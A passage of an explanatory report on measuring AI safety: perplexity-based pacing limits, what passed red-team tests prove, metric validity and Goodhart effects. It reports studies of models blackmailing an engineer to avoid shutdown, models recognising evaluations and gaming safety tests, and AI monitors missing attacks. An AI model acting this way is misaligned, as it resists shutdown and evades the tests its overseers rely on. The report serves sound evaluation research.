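Perplexity is a much simpler metric. A language model reads text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next, its average loss over $N$ tokens and its perplexity are

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The losses are about 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.15. The perplexity is $e^{1.15} \approx 3.2$, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

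In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared basis for safety standards. He thinks the many techniques behind modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that a model acquires during pretraining, when it learns to predict a huge amount of text. If he is right, a model's loss at the end of pretraining shows how much intelligence there is to harness, whichever tasks people later test.

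OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, and the last column converts them to perplexity:

| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
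| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

### OpenAI's proposed limits

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. Developers would agree on a series of limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and none would cross the first until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading models' written reasoning to monitor them.

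On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for similar limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and said AI should pass each limit only with adequate safeguards. Their essay doesn't name an outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. It doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which dangerous skills to test, which matters because Pachocki doesn't know what the next capabilities will be. It can keep falling after models have reached the top score on a benchmark. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a compute threshold such as the EU's $10^{25}$ FLOP does not.

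But companies can't yet compare their loss figures. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.72. The second would appear to have fallen below 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to make mathematical breakthroughs. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI employees replied that this adjustment isn't hard.

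The companies would also need to test their models on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but objected to using it alone as a limit.

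Pretraining loss doesn't register what a model learns afterwards. Developers now put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The Chinese technology page 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives these figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
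|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. This is a serious problem for the proposal because a limit should at least rank models correctly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes a similar gap over a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The capability index is also a constructed metric, so it can't show which model was more dangerous, but it shows that loss missed a lot of progress.

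Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. According to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, Kaplan thinks a change to the training method could raise the loss while barely reducing the model's real ability. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z gives probability zero to any token containing it. Its perplexity on ordinary text is therefore infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

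A limit on pretraining could plausibly also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, since a developer that couldn't improve its base model would look for gains elsewhere. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

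Larsen and colleagues share much of this concern. They think existing base models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They would still support the limit if a reasonable third party enforced it, because it would slow some progress and companies could add other restrictions later. So the strongest case for the limit is that slower pretraining is better than no restriction, which could be true even if perplexity is a poor measure of danger.

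Kaplan suggests tracking other measures alongside loss, including finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. These measures are closer than text prediction to what people worry about, but each needs its own evidence of validity.

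### Whether equal steps mean equal danger

Suppose companies agreed on limits at losses of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, and required the same amount of extra safety work at each. The equal spacing would make sense only if each drop of 0.05 added about the same amount of danger.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale. On an interval scale such as Celsius, one more unit always represents the same increase in the thing measured. Maths tests usually don't work this way. If Alice scores 3 out of 10, Bob 4 and Carol 6, Carol is probably the best at maths, but it would be absurd to conclude that the gap in ability between Bob and Carol is twice the gap between Alice and Bob. Ranking them requires only a positive relationship between scores and ability, but comparing the gaps requires something close to a law of nature.

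Loss has the same problem. The drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 looks about equal to the drop of 0.07 from 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's next range. But some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict every token, and Pachocki acknowledges that this floor is unknown. If the floor is 0.60, the step to GPT-4 removed about 21% of the avoidable loss and the drop from 0.76 would remove 44%. If the floor is 0.30, the figures are 12% and 15%. Even if the floor were known, loss wouldn't measure how much more dangerous the better predictor was.

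Statements about speed have the same problem. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Two indices of overall capability show no such break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a later METR note. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output. Without an interval scale for danger, a regulator can't tell from either trend how fast danger is growing.

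The size of a gain on a capability index depends on a modelling assumption. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The index uses an S-shaped logistic curve to convert benchmark results to capability. Under that curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is the same gain as going from 73% to 88%. Under a Cauchy curve, which has much fatter tails, the second gain is almost twice the first. Lewis thinks the choice of curve has a fairly small effect on the overall picture. The larger worry is that a change in the benchmarks can look like a change in the pace of AI, because researchers keep designing new benchmarks to separate the latest models.

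This criticism seems to apply less to AILuminate's violation rate, since 2% is twice 1%, but that ratio holds only for violations on its prompts. The overall rate also ignores severity, as most safety benchmarks do. Nor does halving the rate halve the danger from a persistent user. If each attempt is independent, someone who makes 200 attempts succeeds 98% of the time against a chatbot that fails on 2% of attempts, 87% of the time against one that fails on 1%, and 18% of the time against one that fails on 0.1%.

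A single limit can work without an interval scale, but models beyond the limit must be more dangerous than models before it, and there must be some evidence that the limit is in roughly the right place. Kaplan's figures suggest that perplexity doesn't meet the first requirement for finished models, though it might for models that have had the same further training. Companies could test this by giving several base models with different losses the same reinforcement learning, then giving copies of one base model different amounts of it. Comparing how well all these models performed harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks and evaded monitoring would show how much knowing a model's loss improves predictions of either ability.

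The evidence for where to put the limit is even weaker. OpenAI published losses for 13 of its own models and noticed the link between a loss of 0.76 and mathematical breakthroughs afterwards. Before training a model that is likely to reach a loss of 0.70, companies could write down which dangerous tasks they expect it to be able to do, and have an outside evaluator test it.

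## What a passed test adds to an assurance claim

People may want to base safety claims on test results such as an AILuminate grade, a certificate under the Chinese refusal standard or a loss below an agreed limit. How much a result adds to such a claim depends on the size of the test and on how likely the metric is to be valid. Simple arithmetic shows that a bigger test can't make up for a doubtful metric.

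### Claim, evidence and reasoning

Engineers in dangerous industries often set out an assurance claim in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

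The argument consists of a claim, evidence and the reasoning that links them. For the hospital, the claim is that the chatbot is safe to deploy with its patients, the evidence is 291 refusals out of 300, and the reasoning is whatever justifies inferring from those refusals that the chatbot is safe for those patients.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, separate a "measured claim", which describes the evidence, from a "useful claim", which describes what the evidence means for the system. In their example, the measured claim is that a set of software tests reached the required coverage. The useful claim is that the software contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging routines that a fault might activate. The measured claim could be true even if the testers measured coverage on the source code, but it supports the useful claim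 only if they measured it on the code the machine actually runs.

People often confuse three sentences about a test like the hospital's:

1. The assessor did the test correctly.
2. The score met the limit.
3. The system is safe for this use.

The logs show whether the assessor ran the test correctly, and comparing the 97% score with the 95% minimum shows that the system passed. A certificate usually covers only these two facts, but its reader usually wants to know whether the system is safe, which requires evidence from outside the test.

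### When conformity replaces the reasoning

A developer can cite conformance to a standard instead of explaining why a test result shows that a system is safe. For example, a developer might argue that a chatbot is safe because the standard requires a refusal rate of 95% and the chatbot scored 97%. This assumes that chatbots scoring at least 95% are safe for how people will use them. The committee that wrote the standard may have had good reasons to think so, but the certificate doesn't include them.

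Aviation has relied on this kind of argument for decades. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper by Graydon and Holloway, notes that people often treat software as fit for safety-critical use "because it conforms to an appropriate standard", though little is known about whether the standards work. The US aviation regulator accepts conformity with one of them, DO-178C, as a way to show that aircraft software meets the regulator's rules. DO-178C covers matters such as whether developers reviewed the software's requirements and how thoroughly they tested the code, but nothing it requires directly measures how the software affects safety.

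Software can meet its requirements and still make a system more dangerous. Graydon and Holloway give the example of a car radio that gets louder as the car speeds up. The radio needs a data link to the engine's controls, and an attacker might use that link to reach the brakes. Testing whether the volume changes correctly wouldn't reveal this risk.

Defenders of these standards cite aviation's excellent safety record. Graydon and Holloway find this unconvincing, because careful developers might both produce safe software and conform to standards, without the conformity being what made the software safe. They call relying on an untested standard an experiment, and an unplanned one if nobody collects the data needed to tell whether the standard works.

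In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out that standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, had no such standard, they add. The only standard cited under the EU's AI Act by late October 2026 covers quality management, so it doesn't fill this gap.

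Some AI researchers have proposed turning good safety-case arguments into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases are useful because they are specific to a context and change as the system does. An argument that was sound for one chatbot could become a formality for the next. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case is used only to approve a decision without scrutiny. In their view, aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

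Writing out an assurance argument doesn't make it correct. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety when the hazards are hard to model. But by writing out its argument, a standards body could at least open its assumptions to criticism. In *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, Graydon and Kelly propose using such arguments to assess whether a standard suits the purpose people rely on it for.

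### What a clean result can prove

Suppose the hospital starts with even odds that a chatbot is safe. How far a pass should change its mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe:

$$\text{new odds of safety} = \text{old odds of safety} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

A ratio of 1 changes nothing. A ratio of 9 turns even odds into 9 to 1, or 90%.

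Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the ratio for a clean result, in which a model gives no harmful reply to any test prompt. Kaur compares an unsafe model, with a harm rate of 0.001, to an acceptable one, with a rate of 0.0005. With 520 prompts, the unsafe model is 0.77 times as likely as the acceptable one to produce a clean result. Dividing the other way, as this report does, gives a ratio of about 1.3, so a clean result raises a 50% probability that the model is acceptable to only 56%.

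The result is weak because the unsafe model would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Comparing it with a model that never does harm raises the ratio only to 1.7.

Common harms are much easier to test for. If the unsafe model does harm on 1% of prompts, a clean result on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of about 14, which raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 93%. With 299 prompts, such a model has less than a 5% chance of a clean result. Kaur calls this chance the false-certification probability.

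A model with a clean result can have more than a 5% chance of being unsafe, even when the test passes fewer than 5% of unsafe models. An acceptable model with a harm rate of 0.5% would get a clean result on 299 prompts only 22% of the time, which is about 4.5 times as often as an unsafe model would. If the model was equally likely to be acceptable or unsafe before the test, a clean result raises the probability that it is acceptable to 82% and leaves an 18% chance that it is unsafe. A regulator that required a clean result would also turn away 78% of these acceptable models.

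The number of prompts needed grows quickly as the harm becomes rarer. Kaur gives these figures for a clean result:

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | To double the odds of safety | To keep false certification below 5% | To raise the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 299,572 | 921,028 |

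The last column is for a regulator that starts from even odds that a model is acceptable and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can run, even a perfectly clean result can't double the odds that the model is acceptable for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000.

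The boundary of 1.4 in 100,000 is based on the assumptions that an acceptable model does half as much harm as an unsafe one and that a result has to double the odds to count as informative. The figures also depend on a fixed scoring rule, because a stricter judge would count more replies as harmful and raise the measured harm rate.

Kaur also treats the prompts as approximately independent, but benchmark developers often write many variations on one template. If prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, then 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Repeated replies to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 counts four problem prompts out of 328, but the testers collected five replies to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers can't work out how often a reply was harmful, which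 is what matters to users.

Skilled testers can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team gets harmful help from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. The team's failure against a new model would then be 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely if the model were acceptable than if it were unsafe. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to match that for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio falls to 1.5. Developers could estimate the team's success rate against unsafe models by having it attack a model known to have the dangerous ability.

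The hospital's certificate allows some failures, so it is evidence about common faults. If a chatbot complied with 10% of the requests in the bank, its chance of reaching the 95% pass mark on 300 requests drawn at random would be less than 1 in 300. So the test is large enough to catch a chatbot that often complies with requests like these.

A model may pass a test that misses the misuse that happens in practice. Kaur notes that a clean result on one set of prompts does not establish a limit on harm in real use unless something links the prompts to that use. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The comparison covers ordinary users, so the benchmarks might still resemble the requests of people trying to do harm.

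### Doubt about the metric itself

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that an argument is wrong. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability only if the argument is sound. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

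The same reasoning applies to a safety metric. Let $v$ be the probability that the metric is valid for the claim someone wants to make. The pass rates in this example are invented:

| | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
| If the metric is valid | 95% | 10% |
| If it isn't | 80% | 80% |

The likelihood ratio of a pass is then

$$\frac{0.95v + 0.80(1-v)}{0.10v + 0.80(1-v)}$$

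The last two columns below are for a different test, one that every safe system passes and every unsafe system fails when the metric is valid. The chances of safety are based on even odds before the test.

| $v$ | Likelihood ratio | Chance of safety after a pass | Ratio for a perfect test | Chance of safety after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 90% | No limit | 100% |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 85% | 12.25 | 92% |
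| 0.5 | 1.94 | 66% | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 1.34 | 57% | 1.42 | 59% |

If the hospital is sure that the metric is valid, a pass raises its confidence in the claim from 50% to 90%. If it thinks the metric is equally likely to be valid or invalid, the same pass raises its confidence only to 66%, and a perfect test would raise it only to 69%.

A larger sample can't remove this limit. More prompts estimate each chatbot's refusal rate more precisely, which brings the test closer to the perfect one. But if the refusal rate is unrelated to the harm in question, 80% of unsafe chatbots pass because their refusal rates really are high, and measuring those rates more precisely won't make them fail. At $v = 0.5$, an unsafe chatbot has at least a 40% chance of passing (half of 80%), however many prompts the assessor uses.

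Validation research helps far more than a bigger test. If validation studies raised $v$ from 0.5 to 0.9, the ratio would rise from 1.94 to 5.5 without any change to the test. A developer who can afford either a bigger test or a study of whether scores predict misuse, but not both, should probably fund the study.

The exact results depend on the made-up numbers, especially the 80%. If only 20% of systems would pass an invalid test, the ratio at $v = 0.5$ would be 3.8, because a system would be less likely to pass for irrelevant reasons. Validity also comes in degrees, and 0.5 isn't an estimate for any real metric.

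With the original numbers, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. At $v = 0.5$, an unsafe system is 4.4 times as likely to fail as a safe one, so a failure lowers the probability that a system is safe from 50% to 19%. A doubtful metric may therefore be useful for deciding which systems to examine more closely, even if it is a poor basis for approving them.

Longer arguments have more steps that could be false. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, in which seven components all had to be true. To have 95% confidence in the conclusion, a reader would need about 99.3% confidence in each component. The hospital's argument from the refusal rate had five steps. If the hospital had 90% confidence in each step, and the steps were independent, it would have only 59% confidence that all five were true.

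Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying confidence in this way for every argument, because different pieces of evidence sometimes support the same conclusion. But multiplication suits a chain like the hospital's, where the argument fails if any step is false.

### Several tests that share one doubt

A developer might respond by passing more tests. If the hospital had unrelated doubts about three metrics, each with $v = 0.5$, three passes would have a combined ratio of $1.94^3 \approx 7.3$, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 88%.

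Now suppose all three tests use the same AI judge, and the doubt is whether the judge detects dangerous help or merely rewards a cautious tone. If it rewards tone, a chatbot that passes one test passes them all. The combined ratio is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95^3 + 0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.10^3 + 0.5 \times 0.80} \approx 2.07$$

and even odds become only 67%, compared with 66% after a single pass. The developer would do better to replace one of the tests with human testers, whose mistakes are less likely to match the judge's.

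*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) provides a real example of shared errors. Eight versions of a setup based on GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to the UK's prime minister into policy topics. Each version disagreed with human coders on about 30% of the questions. If those disagreements were independent, all eight would disagree with the coders on the same question about once in 15,000 questions. Instead, all eight gave the same label, different from the human one, to 191 of the 1,200. The human coders may have been wrong about some of these, since a question can fit two topics, but agreement among the eight versions was clearly weak evidence that a label was right.

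Safety engineers have long combined different kinds of evidence for this reason. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies a safety system backed by two kinds of evidence: tests that found no failures and a proof that the software matched its specification. A mistaken specification could undermine the proof and also cause testers to accept wrong outputs. In one plausible example, adding the proof cut the remaining doubt to a third. In other examples, adding entirely favourable evidence lowered confidence, though Littlewood and Wright don't know whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

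A pass can also reduce confidence in the metric itself. In the example with $v = 0.5$, a pass lowers the probability that the metric is valid from 50% to 40%, because systems pass more often when the metric isn't valid.

Bloomfield and Rushby show how much confidence in a claim depends on whether the evidence is diverse. If testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and an independent analysis of the code gives 90%, together they give 99.5%. But if the reader has only 90% confidence that the two methods are diverse enough, their formula lowers the total to 89.5%. That seems too pessimistic, since testing alone gave 95%. Still, a developer who cites several passed tests should have to explain why they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason.

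### Who bears the doubt

Normally, someone who makes an assurance claim has to justify it. But under the legal presumption in Article 40 of the AI Act, a provider that follows a cited standard doesn't have to show that the standard's metric is valid. In effect, the law sets $v$ to 1 until an authority shows that the system falls short of the legal requirements.

An authority may find it difficult to challenge the presumption of conformity, because the provider holds much of the relevant evidence, such as records of how people misuse a product. If the authority can't prove its case, the people affected by the system suffer the consequences of a bad metric. The presumption would be easier to defend if standards bodies had to publish evidence of validity before the burden of proof shifted, or if providers had to give authorities the data needed to challenge it. The presumption also doesn't bind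 buyers, so a hospital can still ask a vendor why a conforming chatbot is safe for its patients.

Safety margins make developers bear more of the uncertainty. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for margins that account for problems such as tests that fail to reveal everything a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often omit these margins when they apply their own thresholds. A margin helps when a metric is roughly right but imprecise, but raising a refusal test's pass mark from 95% to 98% would do little if the test contained the wrong requests.

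Auditors protect themselves by limiting what they claim. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow language from financial auditing for a scheme in which outside experts examine both how an organisation built a system and what resulted. They tried it on a tool for tagging business documents and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. The assessor gives the whole system one of four grades:

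1. The assessor didn't have enough access to evaluate it.
2. It falls short of baseline expectations in the industry.
3. It meets the baseline, but there isn't enough evidence that it meets best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

The option to report inadequate access is valuable because an auditor without the necessary data might otherwise use something worthless, as some New York auditors did with random scores. But even the top grade doesn't mean that a system is safe or fair. Kim and colleagues don't try to show that better processes cause better outcomes, which they say would take long studies across many fields. A housing agency with the top grade would know that its tool met best practice, but would still have to judge whether that was good enough for the people who need homes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI companies, also includes a scale of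 assurance levels.

Buyers must deal with any doubt that the law and the auditor leave unresolved, and they often know the least about the system. Yorke examined 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services. The UK documents emphasise checks by the public bodies that use AI, while the EU documents assign more of the testing to providers. Both leave important choices about measures and pass marks to the organisations themselves. The UK's template for public transparency records even lets a public body leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf products.

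An overall accuracy figure gives a buyer little protection. The eight versions in Yorke's experiment had accuracies between 68.2% and 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the version. Dropping every question on which the versions disagreed raised one version's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 79%, so a public body should ask which cases the vendor excluded.

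A rule for sending uncertain answers to human reviewers flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the version. A promise to have people review uncertain answers therefore doesn't establish how many they would review. The test doesn't show how well human review works in general, because the score behind the rule may not have measured confidence in the final answer.

### The case for a limited claim

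Kaur thinks critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless have overcorrected. If a model produces no harmful outputs on 520 independent prompts, developers can claim with 95% confidence that its rate of harmful outputs on prompts of the same kind is below about 1 in 174. This doesn't show that the model is safe, but it is more informative than "no harmful outputs observed", and developers already have the data to report it.

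A limited claim also needs less reasoning to support it. Barrett and colleagues note that developers may be able to hold a weaker claim with more confidence than a stronger one. The doubt about $v$ concerns the inference from refusals to safety, so it has almost no effect on a claim about refusals alone. That claim still depends on the scorer recognising refusals correctly.

A limited claim is still enough to rule out a chatbot that readily complies with dangerous requests, or to show that an update has made a chatbot worse. The main risk is that a salesperson will shorten "refused 97% of these requests" to "certified safe". Honest wording on the certificate can't prevent this, but it makes the exaggeration easier to spot.

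Yorke proposes a short assurance record that lists the intended use, the version tested, the cases left out, the properties not tested and who is responsible for the assessment. For the hospital's chatbot, the central entry might read: "This version refused 291 of 300 direct, single-turn requests drawn at random from the bank. We did not test long conversations, skilled attackers or the accuracy of medical advice." The hospital would then know that it had to run its own test of the medical advice.

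## How a required metric changes once developers aim at it

A validation study covers systems as they were when the data were collected, and its result may no longer hold if developers later build systems to score well. In the earlier example with invented pass rates, 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones passed a valid test, so a pass raised the probability that a system was safe from 50% to 90%. Suppose a law now makes passing a condition of sale, and half of the unsafe systems that would have failed now pass without becoming any safer. Then 55% of unsafe systems pass, the likelihood ratio falls from 9.5 to 1.7, and a pass raises the probability of safety from 50% to only 63%.

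### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Economists ran into this problem in British monetary policy. Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of a paper from the 1970s, calls the experience of operating a new approach that the authorities adopted in 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

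People usually shorten Goodhart's law to the claim that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. The original is more useful here because it is about a relationship between two things, which is what a validation study reports, such as a finding that chatbots with higher refusal rates are harder to misuse. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns real rather than spurious relationships, ones that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. A validation study can therefore be correct when researchers publish it and wrong once the metric is required, without anyone having made a mistake.

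The psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a number for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. So the number becomes less informative, and the activity may also get worse. For example, an AI company might move its best testers from open-ended attempts to misuse a chatbot to work on the required refusal test, which would raise its score but make the chatbot less safe.

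A score can rise in at least three ways without any improvement in the property it is meant to measure. A developer can select favourable data or settings, train the system on material like the test, or end up with a system that behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Each damages validity differently, so a remedy for one may not fix another.

### Selecting favourable data or settings

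A developer can raise a score without changing the system. The chatbot that would refuse 93% of the whole bank of dangerous requests had about a one-in-ten chance of reaching the 95% pass mark on a random draw of 300. If its developer can try ten independent draws and submit the best, its chance of passing rises to about 65%.

The choice of test material can affect a safety metric much more than chance does. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that an AI monitor watching for harmful actions by another AI missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. A standard that fixed the formula for the miss rate but left the choice of attacks to the developer would therefore let the result vary more than a hundredfold. The paper doesn't show that any developer has deliberately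 chosen easy attacks.

The cases above contain some evidence of selection. Some developers reported τ²-Bench scores with the reasoning setting that added 3 to 5 points, though they may have had a good reason to use it. Some New York employers paid for bias audits and then declined to post them.

This is the easiest of the three problems for a standard to fix. A standards body can specify the settings, have the assessor draw the sample, and require developers to disclose every run. Selection doesn't change the system, so any earlier evidence that the metric was valid still applies to a score from a fair draw.

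### Training on material like the test

Training is harder to deal with because it changes the system. Anthropic's researchers tried it on a safety test that some of the company's models had failed. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started with fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over three versions of the test. The researchers then gave copies of the model different kinds of extra training:

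| Training material | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with replies that avoid misbehaving | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with replies that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

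The last two kinds of training did equally well on the test. But training on similar dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits that the researchers had kept out of training. The model trained to give advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour, although it was trained on far less material, which was also much less like the test.

Similarly, when Anthropic used the test-like dilemmas to train the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

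A score of 1% doesn't have a fixed meaning. Before the extra training, the test was a reasonable sample of a broader fault. Afterwards, anyone interpreting the score also had to know how the developer had achieved it, which a certificate that reports only the score leaves out.

Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on a test still makes sense for a narrow problem, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak, because the test then covers most of what matters. Training on broader material doesn't automatically work. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

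The experiments used older models and one family of tests. Anthropic was studying its own products, and no law required the test. The audits are also metrics and could fail in the same way if developers trained towards them. So the study shows that a safety score can fail to reflect a model's broader behaviour, but not how often this would happen under a mandate.

A model can also be exposed to a test's contents by accident. Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* (2026), note that OpenAI inadvertently mixed several standard benchmarks into GPT-4's training data, and that researchers found similar contamination with Llama 2. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how a web-search benchmark's answers ended up in papers and blog posts, where a model could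 come across them during the test. A test required by law would probably attract even more published discussion.

### Systems that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently under test. The company's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. The emissions measured in the test were therefore a poor guide to the car's emissions on the road. Gasser and colleagues point out that an AI model could do something similar without anyone designing it to.

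Models consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on the institute's tests of models before release. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

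The 96% figure doesn't show that the test was invalid. A model might consider the possibility and then do what it would have done anyway. Or it might suspect a test just as often during real work, in which case its behaviour in tests would still be a good guide. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share $s$ of test runs and a share $u$ of real uses. It misbehaves at rate $b$ when it suspects a test and at rate $c$ when it doesn't. If the test is otherwise realistic, then

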